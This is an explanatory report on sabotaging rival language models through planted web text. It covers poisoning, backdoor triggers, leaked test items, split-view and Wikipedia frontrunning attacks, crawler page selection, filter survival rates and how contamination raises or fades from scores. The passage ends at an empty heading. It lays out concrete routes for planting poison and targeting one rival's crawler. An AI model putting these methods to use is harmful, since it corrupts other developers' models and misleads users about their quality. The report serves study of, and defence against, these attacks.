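# Sabotaging rival AI models through web data: poisoned text and leaked test questions

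## How web text can affect a rival model's test scores

Large language models are AI systems that learn to write by predicting text, much of it from the public web. Their developers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that treats a high score as a proxy for a good model, and developers who choose training data with the next score in mind. A developer might therefore try to sabotage a competitor by putting text on the web that spoils the competitor's scores or makes its model worse. Below, "the saboteur" is the developer that plants the text and "the rival" is the competitor.

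When an outside body tests each model separately, a developer seems to have no direct way to lower a rival's score. In a typical example, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation, the research organisation runs 484 of the benchmark's 500 real programming problems on its own infrastructure. Each model attempts the problems alone and gets its own score. Nothing a saboteur submits affects the rival's score, and the saboteur can push the rival down the ranking only by scoring higher itself. (Leaderboards that rate models by head-to-head votes are different, since each result depends on the other models.) When models are scored separately, one developer can damage another's score only through something they share.

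Of the inputs that AI developers share, the web is the one that any outsider can write to. Developers get much of their web text from Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit has built since 2007. The archive's October 2026 collection alone holds 2.16 billion pages and includes 830.1 million addresses that the crawler had never visited before, according to Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts Common Crawl's share of the available documents at 97% in Dolma 3, an open training set, and at 100% in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. It is less clear how far this applies to the big commercial developers, which may run their own crawlers. Graf and colleagues caution that these crawlers may differ in scope,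 frequency and filtering.

### From a web page to a published score

The process starts when someone publishes a page or comments on someone else's page. A crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds, then collects some pages and misses others, partly because many sites block it. Publishing text on the web is the most open entry point because it requires no access to the rival. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an outsider could have used it against ten popular datasets.

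Next, software reduces each saved page to plain text, discarding menus and other page elements. Graf and colleagues found that readers' comments generally make it into the text, but automated advertisements never do, because Common Crawl saves pages before the advertisements load. Filters then remove duplicates, pages in unwanted languages and text that looks low-quality. In a simulation with the public tools behind Dolma 3, Graf and colleagues estimated that an attempt to plant a comment on a page from the crawl has about a 0.13% chance of getting it into the finished training set, which is low for any one page, though a saboteur can try many pages.

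Careful developers search the training text for test questions and near copies and remove them, a step they call decontamination. *FLUX* (2026), which describes the preparation of one such text collection, reports that a search of about 62 million documents for overlap with nine benchmarks flagged 243, or roughly four in a million. Nearly half of those (117) overlapped with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Documents this rare wouldn't be found by reading, so developers depend on the matching rule, and a rule that looks for shared runs of words can miss a reworded question. Filters applied before this step can also increase contamination. Common Crawl's site summarizes one finding of Godey and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, as neural quality filters amplifying benchmark contamination.

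The text left after filtering goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training then uses a smaller, more selective set of material, such as sample answers, human ratings and practice tasks, to turn the model into an assistant or an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools). Planted text can enter at this stage too. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that developers may gather post-training material from large numbers of people, and Wu and colleagues add that some of it comes as ready-made datasets advertised as improving benchmark scores. Post-training can also weaken what the model learned in pretraining, so planted text that passes every filter may still have little effect on the finished model.

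Web text can also affect a model's score during the benchmark run. Many current tests give the model a computer, and sometimes web access, so it can come across an answer while taking the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that agents in one of its own evaluations had found a solution string that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file. If the model has web access, a page containing the answers would have the same effect.

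Text meant for pretraining has to be online before the rival collects its data, possibly long before the model comes out, and the saboteur cannot choose which models will be trained on it. A page that an agent might find during a test only has to be online while the test is running. The evaluator then publishes a score, and readers usually see little besides that score and the model's name.

### Test items, leaks and poison

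Suppose a benchmark of school arithmetic contains this test item: "A ferry carries 18 cars on each crossing. It makes seven crossings a day from Monday to Saturday and four on Sunday. How many cars can it carry in a week? Answer: 828." The item is meant to test whether a model can work through several steps.

Now suppose a pupil posts the question with its answer on a homework forum, and the forum ends up in a model's training text. The model may then produce 828 from memory, and its success no longer measures arithmetic. This is contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, define it more broadly, as information correlated with the answer that reaches the system by a route other than the ability under test. Besides leaked items, they count:

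- the source documents from which somebody wrote the item
- news of an outcome that the model was supposed to predict
- training text so full of one kind of problem that the model can follow the pattern without the intended reasoning
- answers that the model picks up during the test, as in the CAISI case.

Benchmark makers commonly protect against leaked items in two ways. The first is a canary string, a unique code placed in every benchmark file. Developers can drop any document that contains the code, and a model that can reproduce it was very probably trained on the files. This works when people copy whole files in good faith, but it would do little against a saboteur, who can leave the code out. The second is a private test set, whose items the makers never publish. This blocks the most direct route, because saboteurs cannot plant items they have never seen. However, Angulo and colleagues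 argue that the source material may still be online and that a capable agent may still find answers during the run.

A poisoned page does not need to contain any test questions. For example, a page could present transport puzzles with worked solutions that look like ordinary homework help but all make the same mistake with the odd day of the week. If enough pages like it reached the training text, a model might learn the mistake and get the ferry question wrong, along with every similar question its users ask. NIST uses the term "data poisoning" for attacks in which an adversary controls part of the training data. In this report, the term also means that the adversary aims to change the model in a way its developer does not want.

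Poisoning can also be selective. In another version of the page, the solutions are correct except where a problem contains one particular phrase. A model that learned this pattern would calculate normally unless a problem contained the phrase. This behaviour is called a backdoor, and the input that sets it off is called the trigger. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. A backdoor is a weak way to sabotage test scores, because the score changes only if the benchmark happens to contain the trigger. Otherwise, the damage would show up only when people use the model.

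### What the rival stands to lose

Planting test items is the least obvious form of sabotage because it raises the rival's score. The harm comes later, if somebody shows that the model had seen the answers and readers stop trusting the score. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, show how much such a discovery can change a model's ranking. They tested four base models (models that have been through pretraining only) on 20 benchmarks and recorded which test items each could write out in full, with answers, from memory. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the highest average score of the four, but the lowest once they marked every such item as wrong. This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items anyway, but a result like this could embarrass a company after a good launch.

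The saboteur would also have difficulty harming only the rival it is targeting. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the frontier models the company tested, including its own, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that benchmark and advised other developers to stop too. A leak into widely used data discredits the test for every developer, so the rival may lose no more than its competitors do. The saboteur can keep the pages it planted out of its own training data, but it can't control which other developers train on them.

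A saboteur could instead try to push the score down, for instance by posting wrong answers to known test questions. The damage would be immediate and would not depend on later exposure. But correct copies of popular questions may already be on the web, and the wrong ones would have to outweigh them. Developers are also more likely to investigate a score that is lower than they expected than one that is higher.

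Poisoned web text can also make a rival's model worse in use. Graf and colleagues list degrading model quality as one of two broad aims an attacker might have. Their examples are a model that the attacker can more easily get to produce harmful outputs, and a model that responds with nonsense to certain phrases, so that people who ask about those topics get nothing useful. The rival would lose customers, possibly without any drop in its published benchmark scores.

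Finally, the rival may have to spend money on cleaning its data. NIST warns that finding poisoned samples in a large training corpus may be very difficult, and Graf and colleagues note that removing their effects may require training a new model from scratch. Even if the planted text does nothing, a developer that suspects poisoning has to spend some money checking for it. This is probably the easiest harm for a saboteur to cause, but also the one a large developer could most easily absorb.

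### Accidents and cheating

Most of these effects can occur without a saboteur. Test items get onto the web because people discuss them, copy them into teaching material or build benchmarks from documents that are already public. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source software projects, whose discussions and fixes were public before anyone turned them into a test. OpenAI describes one task that could be passed only by using a parameter that the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. Its model GPT-5.2 solved the task after recalling, in its written reasoning, roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter, information that came from ordinary release notes.

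Developers can also raise their own models' scores by training on test questions. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) showed that, after training on leaked benchmark data, models with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat models fifty times their size on most of the tasks. Godey and colleagues deliberately included complete test sets in the late training of their own Gaperon models and openly reported a substantial effect on the results. Other developers have faced accusations of doing this without disclosing it. Computing's *Leading AI models accused of cheating benchmark tests* describes evidence that several leading models could reproduce items from popular benchmarks, but leaves open whether developers included those items in training on purpose. In a milder practice that Qin and colleagues call benchmaxxing, a developer tunes its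 model to a benchmark's style and format without training on the test items.

Sabotage differs from both in who placed the text and why, and neither can be determined from a score. Angulo and colleagues compare this to two students who both get 92% in an exam, one by reasoning and the other by using the answer key. Even if a model recites the ferry question word for word, that proves only that the question was in its training data. The pupil on the forum, the model's own developer or a competitor could have put it there. Nobody has publicly traced any of the leaks described here to a competitor. This ambiguity would help a saboteur, because suspicion is likely to fall first on the developer whose score went up. It would also let a developer that did cheat blame somebody else.

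## Getting planted text into shared training data

A saboteur first has to get its text into data that the rival will collect. Until 2023, research on poisoning mostly skipped this step. Hundreds of papers assumed that an attacker could change a training set, then studied the damage. Carlini and colleagues found two ways an outsider could change a training set without guessing which parts of the web somebody would collect. Both exploit the timing of data collection.

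### Pages that change after the curator has seen them

The curators of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. This saves storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems, but the content at an address may change between the time the curator lists it and the time a user downloads it. Carlini and colleagues named the attack that exploits such changes "split-view poisoning" because the curator and the user see different versions of the same page.

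Owners rent their website names, or domains, so an attacker can take one over once the owner stops paying. Carlini and colleagues looked for lapsed domains in ten datasets. Three were collections of faces (PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face), and seven paired images with captions (CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, COYO-700M, LAION-400M and three larger LAION sets). Between 0.29% and 6.48% of each dataset came from expired domains, and the share was generally higher in older datasets. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, roughly 41,000 or 75,000 images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to collect.

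The attack only matters if people still download these datasets. To find out, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only when a single visitor asked for at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, and they still recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To avoid doing harm, they answered every image request with a "not found" error and offered to return the domains to their former owners. They also searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for signs that anyone had already carried out the attack, and found none.

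The researchers tested poisoned images in their own copy of LAION-400M. For each target picture, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on the result. The model gave the target picture the wrong label they had chosen in 60% of cases. In a second test, a safety filter flagged harmless pictures as explicit in about 90% of cases.

Split-view poisoning is probably less of a threat to language models. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so all its users get the same text, and nobody can alter an old crawl by buying a domain later. The attack would still work on any text dataset that consists of a list of web addresses.

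### Edits timed to a snapshot

The second attack targets stored copies of web pages. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but its editors undo most vandalism quickly. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, forbids crawlers from copying the live pages and publishes complete snapshots instead. If a bad edit is online when the snapshot captures that article, it stays in the snapshot permanently, even if an editor removes it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues called this frontrunning poisoning.

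The attacker needs good timing, because each snapshot of English Wikipedia took nearly a day to make and copied different articles at different hours. But the snapshots went through the articles in the same order and at about the same speed each time, and Wikimedia published the starting time. Carlini and colleagues used past snapshots to predict when the next one would reach a given article. Most predictions fell within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time. That estimate could itself be wrong by up to 27 minutes on average, so they assumed an attacker could predict the time to within about an hour.

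An hour is often good enough, since about 32% of the reversions in their data came more than an hour after the edit. Combining the timing errors with the reversion delays, they estimated that an attacker could have got bad edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions tend to be more vulnerable because they take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

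These figures come from records of past edits. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves because they thought it would be unethical, and they told Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing. The estimates also ignore bans and limits on how fast one person can edit. The researchers doubted that anyone would ever poison Wikipedia on this scale, but a saboteur would need far fewer articles.

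### Hashes and delayed snapshots

Carlini and colleagues proposed using cryptographic hashes to defend against split-view poisoning. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. If the curator publishes a hash for each image, users can discard every download that doesn't match. This stops the attack completely but also discards a lot of harmless data, because websites often resize or re-encode their images. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of the harmless images, but an attacker could design images to get past it.

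Six of the ten datasets have since adopted hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and the four LAION sets. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Users can still skip the check, and many prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

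They suggested that Wikimedia could counter frontrunning by copying articles in random order over a full day. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to deal with vandalism, so this would protect about 89.5% of articles from a bad edit, as long as the attacker didn't keep restoring it. This would add little time, since the English snapshot already took most of a day. Wikimedia could also hold each copied article for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before release. Editors had reverted about 50% of bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day, so the delay would leave a fifth as many in the snapshot. Users would get slightly older text, and Wikimedia would have to decide which moderators to trust. Neither defence would work against an edit that nobody notices.

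Wikimedia does not appear to have adopted either one, though it has changed its snapshots in other ways. Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a decision to release them monthly instead of twice a month, which halves the number of opportunities to plant text. The foundation also introduced a second set of files from a new system. These come with hashes, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). The hashes can confirm that a file arrived intact, but they can't reveal a bad edit that was already in the article. The timing measurements from 2022 may not apply to the new system, but the old one still produces its file of current articles, and the foundation had no plan to remove it as of early 2026.

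Some developers may not use snapshots. On its Hugging Face dataset page, Wikimedia Enterprise advertises a service, free or paid, with a feed of every change as it happens. A developer that follows the feed receives corrections soon after the bad edits, and an outsider would struggle to predict when the developer will freeze the copy it trains on.

### How a crawler picks its pages

None of these defences is easy to apply to the open web. An ordinary page has no trusted original version to compare it with, and usually no moderators to review each change. A saboteur can publish text and wait for a crawler, but any given crawl misses most of the web's pages.

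In *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, explained to Thrush (2022) how Common Crawl selects pages. It keeps a database of addresses found through links and through sitemaps, the lists of pages that site owners publish. It drops an address after 13 months without any sign of it. Before each crawl, software gives every address a score based on the page's rank. The score rises with the time since the last visit, and pages that the crawler has never visited get a bonus. The crawler then takes the highest-scoring pages from each site, up to a limit. Common Crawl also adds addresses to the database partly at random.

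The number of addresses that the database holds for a site depends on the site's harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily people can reach it by following links. Every other site adds to this score 1 divided by the number of links on the shortest path from it to the site being scored. For example, 100 sites that link directly to the site and 1,000 that are two links away contribute 100 + 500 = 600. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* describes this measure as harder to inflate with networks of spam sites than PageRank, a better-known alternative. A new site with few incoming links will therefore get few pages into the crawl, whereas a comment on an established site benefits from that site's score.

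Opponents of AI run tools that feed deliberately bad text to crawlers, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of several of them in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. One tool, Poison Fountain, generates fluent text and code with deliberate errors. Another, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of linked pages of incoherent text. The researchers identified eight public web addresses that Reddit users had described as serving such material, then looked for that material in Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026.

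They found 564 distinct documents from three of the eight. The other five had contributed nothing, mostly for mundane reasons. One blocked AI crawlers, and another assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl saved the page without it. Poison Fountain's own feed accounted for only 14 documents. These numbers are tiny compared with the roughly two billion pages in a single monthly crawl, but they show that an outsider can get deliberately false text into the archive just by putting it online.

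### What the filters remove

Dataset builders often discard more than 90% of the text that a crawler collects. To see whether they would also discard the tools' output, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the filtering steps behind several public datasets. This table gives the share of documents that survived the steps for three of them:

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
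| Nepenthes pages modelled on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than the ordinary crawl did, partly because only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English. But the filters clearly weren't responding to the errors either. When the researchers read a sample of the text, they found defects in 69.6% of it. Most of the rejected documents failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, and that rule rejected genuine technical documentation even more often. Filters that use a trained model to judge quality didn't help either. On its own, DCLM's model rated 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl.

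Layout can matter more than content. Zhang and colleagues built a maze of nonsense pages with a FineWeb survival rate of 91.9%, and a single formatting change cut that rate to 16.4%. They also tested material from three published poisoning attacks, which survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of clean versions of the same documents.

Code gets through more easily. The filtering rules for the training data of StarCoder2, a family of open code-writing models, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. About two thirds of the code that the researchers checked was defective, both before filtering (66.5%) and after (65.2%). StarCoder2's training data comes from public code repositories, not web pages, so this result assumes that somebody uploads the poisoned code to one. Anyone can do that, so a code host may be a better entry point than a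 website. However, AI developers can test code by running it, which they can't do with prose.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, limits what a saboteur gains by posting the same page many times. One home-made maze in the study reused its pages under different addresses, so its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. Comments are harder to catch this way. Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents did not affect whether their simulated comments survived, probably because each was on a different page.

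Their overall estimate of 0.13% is the product of three numbers. About 3.4% of the crawled pages had a comment section, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Most attempts therefore fail because the page has no comments. On pages that do, an attempt has about a 4% chance of succeeding. This may be an overestimate, because the simulated comments didn't have to get past spam protection. The filters removed most of the pages, but the planted comments were not the main reason, since only 7.2% of the pages passed with their original comments.

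Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' test, this removed the poison that looked unnatural, such as strings meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two thirds of the planted claims survived. A false statement in ordinary prose is harder to remove because the rewriting is supposed to preserve meaning.

The effect of any text that remains depends on how much developers take from each source and whether they repeat the sources they trust. Carlini and colleagues report that Wikipedia made up over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of an open dataset called the Pile. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 at 0.067%. These shares don't all measure the same thing, but a poisoned Wikipedia article would still have mattered far more to BERT than to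 a model trained on Dolma 3.

All of these survival rates come from public filtering methods, and the rates at large commercial developers could be much lower. The simulations seem about right for public data. Zhang and colleagues' version of the FineWeb filters kept 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages. Two of the 2025 crawls behind the real FineWeb contained 36 such pages, so about one should have survived, and the researchers found one among more than 443 million documents.

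### Who else receives the text

Text in a shared crawl is available to everyone who uses it, so a saboteur cannot target only one rival. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation report which found that 64% of 47 language models were trained on at least one filtered version of Common Crawl's archive.

A saboteur could use differences between filters to target a particular developer, though only crudely. Poison Fountain's text was about 500 times as likely to pass C4's filters as DCLM's, so the same page could reach one developer and miss another. The saboteur would have to know the rival's filters. Developers of open datasets publish theirs, and Graf and colleagues warn that this makes them easier to target. They also expect groups that train models in less common languages to be more exposed, because an attacker can more easily fill a large share of a small body of text. A saboteur would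 probably most want to harm a big commercial rival, which is harder to single out by either method.

A saboteur may find it easier to target a rival that runs its own crawler. Websites that use Poison Fountain already send its output only to visitors they identify as crawlers. In principle, a site could send planted text only to one company's crawler, so that no other company would collect it. This would work only on sites the saboteur controls and only if the crawler is recognisable. It would also leave evidence, since the rival could open the same page in an ordinary browser and see different text.

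## What leaked test items do to a model's score

Test items that a saboteur plants in a rival's training text will raise the rival model's score only if the finished model retains them. Outsiders can't check this on most commercial models because they don't know what text the developers used. Researchers therefore train their own models on text that includes some test items, then compare the scores on those items with the scores on similar items they kept out.

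Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random positions in the training text. Each question included its correct answer and appeared between 4 and 144 times. They held out another 10,000 questions with the same mix of benchmarks, so a model that had memorised nothing should score about the same on both groups. The benchmarks contained many near-identical questions, which could have revealed answers to the held-out group, so the team removed these first. To check the removal, they tested a heavily contaminated model and a clean one on held-out questions, and the two scored 42.2% and 41.9%.

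### How far the score rises

The result depends partly on how much text the model trains on, which developers count in tokens (words or parts of words). According to a rule known as the Chinchilla scaling law, a developer with a fixed computing budget gets the best model by using about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call such a training run compute-optimal. This table gives the accuracy of four compute-optimal models on the held-out questions and on the planted ones:

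| Model size (parameters) | Held-out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Including four copies of the test questions in the training text raised the 774-million-parameter model's score by about 15 percentage points. From this, Bordt and colleagues inferred that a single copy could add as much as 3 points, even though one copy of 10,000 questions makes up only about 0.003% of that model's training text. Three points is probably near the top of the range, since single copies in preliminary tests often added only one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

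Larger models gained more from the same leak. When every model trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of the leaked test questions raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20.

In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to rate the right option above a few wrong ones. Many newer benchmarks require a full written answer, and a few leaked copies of the test may not raise scores on these. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put the whole test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, in models' training data. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about as badly as models trained on none, but scores jumped to the maximum at around 100 copies.

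Even then, models had more trouble reciting long solutions than short ones. Their scores also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. But the largest model in this study had only 344 million parameters. The thresholds could be quite different for a commercial model, which might solve many of the problems without having seen them.

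### Dilution and forgetting

Leaked test items raise a model's score less when the training run includes more clean text. For Bordt and colleagues' smallest model, 12 copies of each item added 18 points when the run was twice the compute-optimal length, but made no measurable difference when it was 15 times the compute-optimal length.

Commercial developers often go well past the compute-optimal length. Meta reportedly trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a run of that size would be about 107 times the compute-optimal length:

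7 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 140 billion tokens

15 trillion ÷ 140 billion ≈ 107

That is about seven times the ratio at which 12 copies stopped affecting the small model's score. If the pattern holds for larger models, a few leaked copies would have no visible effect on the score, particularly if they appeared early in training.

Dilution works because models forget the leaked items as training continues. To observe this, Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model on one compute-optimal amount of text, put all the planted copies into a second, equal amount, and then continued with clean text. After one more such amount, the planted copies still raised the score, however many had been used. After five more, even 144 copies made no difference.

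OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. Researchers trained a partly finished version on four copies of each question from four benchmarks, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. Continuing normal training for 13% of the remaining time removed 87% of that gain. The gain was no longer significant on two of the benchmarks and had fallen to about 2 points on the other two.

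Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. A model's parameters are the sum of all the small updates it has received during training, so weight decay gradually shrinks the contribution of old updates. The fraction of an update from step *t*₁ that remains at step *t*₂ is

w = (1 − γλ) × (1 − γλ) × …, with one factor for each step in between,

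where γ is the learning rate (the size of the updates, which can vary from step to step) and λ is the strength of the decay. For example, if γλ is 0.00003, then after 100,000 steps the fraction is 0.99997^100,000, or about 5%.

In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, models forgot test questions even faster than this formula implies. The formula needs only the training settings, so the researchers could apply it to models they couldn't afford to train. They estimated that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The Llama estimate assumes a value for the weight decay, and a leak in the remaining 90% of that run might still have had some effect.

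In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 210 billion tokens, seven times the compute-optimal budget. When they scattered the copies throughout the run, 4 copies added about 1 point and 144 added 19. They also planted a separate group of questions only in the second of these seven budgets, as in the earlier study. This time, 144 copies still had a statistically significant effect after five more budgets of training, so heavy repetition may leave a lasting trace. However, 4 copies also appeared to have a significant effect, while the numbers in between did not. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups of questions differed in some way unrelated to the leak. Such a difference could have affected the result for 144 copies too.

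In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested dilution in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They planted up to 256 copies of each test item or other text in training collections of 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Models memorised a text better when it made up a larger share of the collection, so the same number of copies had less effect in the larger one. The models could forget text that appeared only early in training. These models are closer in size to some that people use, but 500 billion tokens is a thirtieth of what Meta reportedly used for Llama 3.

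### When a leak lasts

A saboteur would want its text to appear late in training or repeatedly. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, questions had the strongest effect when their copies were spread evenly over the whole run. Questions concentrated near the end had less effect, and those that appeared mostly near the start had the least, as expected.

Developers may shuffle their text before training, as OLMo 2's developers did. The date a page went online then has little to do with when the model sees it. Copies of a question on many sites would be scattered through the training run, which is close to the pattern that models memorize best.

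A leak's effect also lasts longer when developers reuse training data. When Bordt and colleagues kept training a model on the same 100 million tokens instead of fresh text, forgetting levelled off before it was complete. Their estimates for large models may therefore overstate forgetting when developers train on favoured sources several times.

Some developers also save their best text for the later stages, where weight decay has less time to act. *Gaperon* gradually increased the share of high-quality text during training. Quality filters can amplify contamination, so if other developers use them to choose late-stage text, they could concentrate leaks where they do the most damage. The effect of a late leak seems limited, though. *Gaperon*'s deliberately contaminated models did only moderately better than comparable open models, even when test sets made up 75% of the late training mix.

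Post-training uses much less data, so a few copies of a test can have a large effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Training it on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six benchmarks gave an average score of 53.3%, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the score more than the leak did, to 61.2%, but took far more data.

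Post-training can also undo the effect of a leak. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models further on MATH's official practice problems. This made clean models better at predicting the solutions to the test problems, but it made heavily contaminated models worse. The contaminated models also learned from the practice problems, but not enough to make up for the test solutions they forgot.

### Leaks in altered form

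So far, the planted items have been exact copies, which are the easiest for a developer to remove. A filter that looks for shared runs of words would miss this rewording of the earlier ferry question: "Every day except Sunday, a boat with space for 18 cars sails seven times. On Sundays it makes only four trips. Find the most cars it could transport in a week."

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on rephrased MMLU questions that a standard overlap filter missed. Its MMLU score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about level with GPT-4, one of the best models at the time. Training on rephrased questions from GSM-8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, raised its score on that test from 28.7% to 95.3%. The exposure was extreme, however. For MMLU, the model went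 through the rephrased test 16 times in a separate training stage, without a large body of other text mixed in.

Schaeffer and colleagues got the opposite result. They trained models on exact copies of the MATH problems and tested them on versions with new wording or numbers, and the gain disappeared. Their models were tiny and may have learned only strings of words, whereas a larger model can recognise the same problem in another form.

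In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for altered test items in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They call training text "soft contamination" if it poses the same task as a test item, or gives the method for solving it, in different words. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, using one AI model to find similar texts and others to judge whether they matched. Every task in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one match, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

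They then measured how such matches affect a score, using MuSR, a reasoning benchmark with no matches in the data they had searched. They wrote four altered versions of each item in half of the benchmark and mixed these into post-training data at roughly the rate they had estimated for MBPP, or 4 versions of each item per 10,000 examples. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy on the other half of the benchmark was 10 to 11 points higher than in models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse. A private test set might therefore not fully protect a score, since a model could improve on secret items by training on public items of the same type.

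The effect varied a lot between benchmarks. On the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, altered versions barely helped, and one set of changes lowered the score by more than 8 points. Some of the gains may also be real. Altered versions of MBPP tasks raised the score on another programming benchmark, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model may have become better at programming. On MuSR, the gains didn't carry over to a separate set of detective puzzles, but the main model scored close to chance on those anyway.

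Leaked questions from one test can raise a model's score on another, even without being reworded. When Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained a partly finished model on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, its score on the harder ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 points. They think this is because such benchmarks contain similar questions.

Test answers can also pass from one model to another through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2025), in *Data Laundering*, trained a teacher on the answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then trained a student on a different set of medical exam questions, so that it never saw GPQA. The student learned by minimising a combined error:

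L = (1 − α) × L_hard + α × L_soft

Here L_hard measures how far the student is from the correct medical answers, L_soft measures how far it is from the teacher's numerical scores for the possible answers, and α sets the balance between them. A very small student scored 73.9%, when it would otherwise have scored 25.8%, about the same as guessing. Even with α at 0.1, a similar student scored 48.5%.

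The researchers also used each student as the teacher of the next one. When training relied entirely on the teacher's scores (α = 1), accuracy fell only from 74.7% after the first round to 72.2% after the fifth. With α at 0.6, it fell from 70.7% to 54.0%.

A developer could pick up a leak this way without knowing it, since the training questions would look clean. But the effect was much weaker in a more modern student, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which reached only 39.4%. The experiments used only multiple-choice questions and small datasets, and the student received the teacher's exact scores. Ordinary text from the teacher contains much less information, so a developer that collects another model's answers from the web would probably absorb less of the leak.

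### What a saboteur would need

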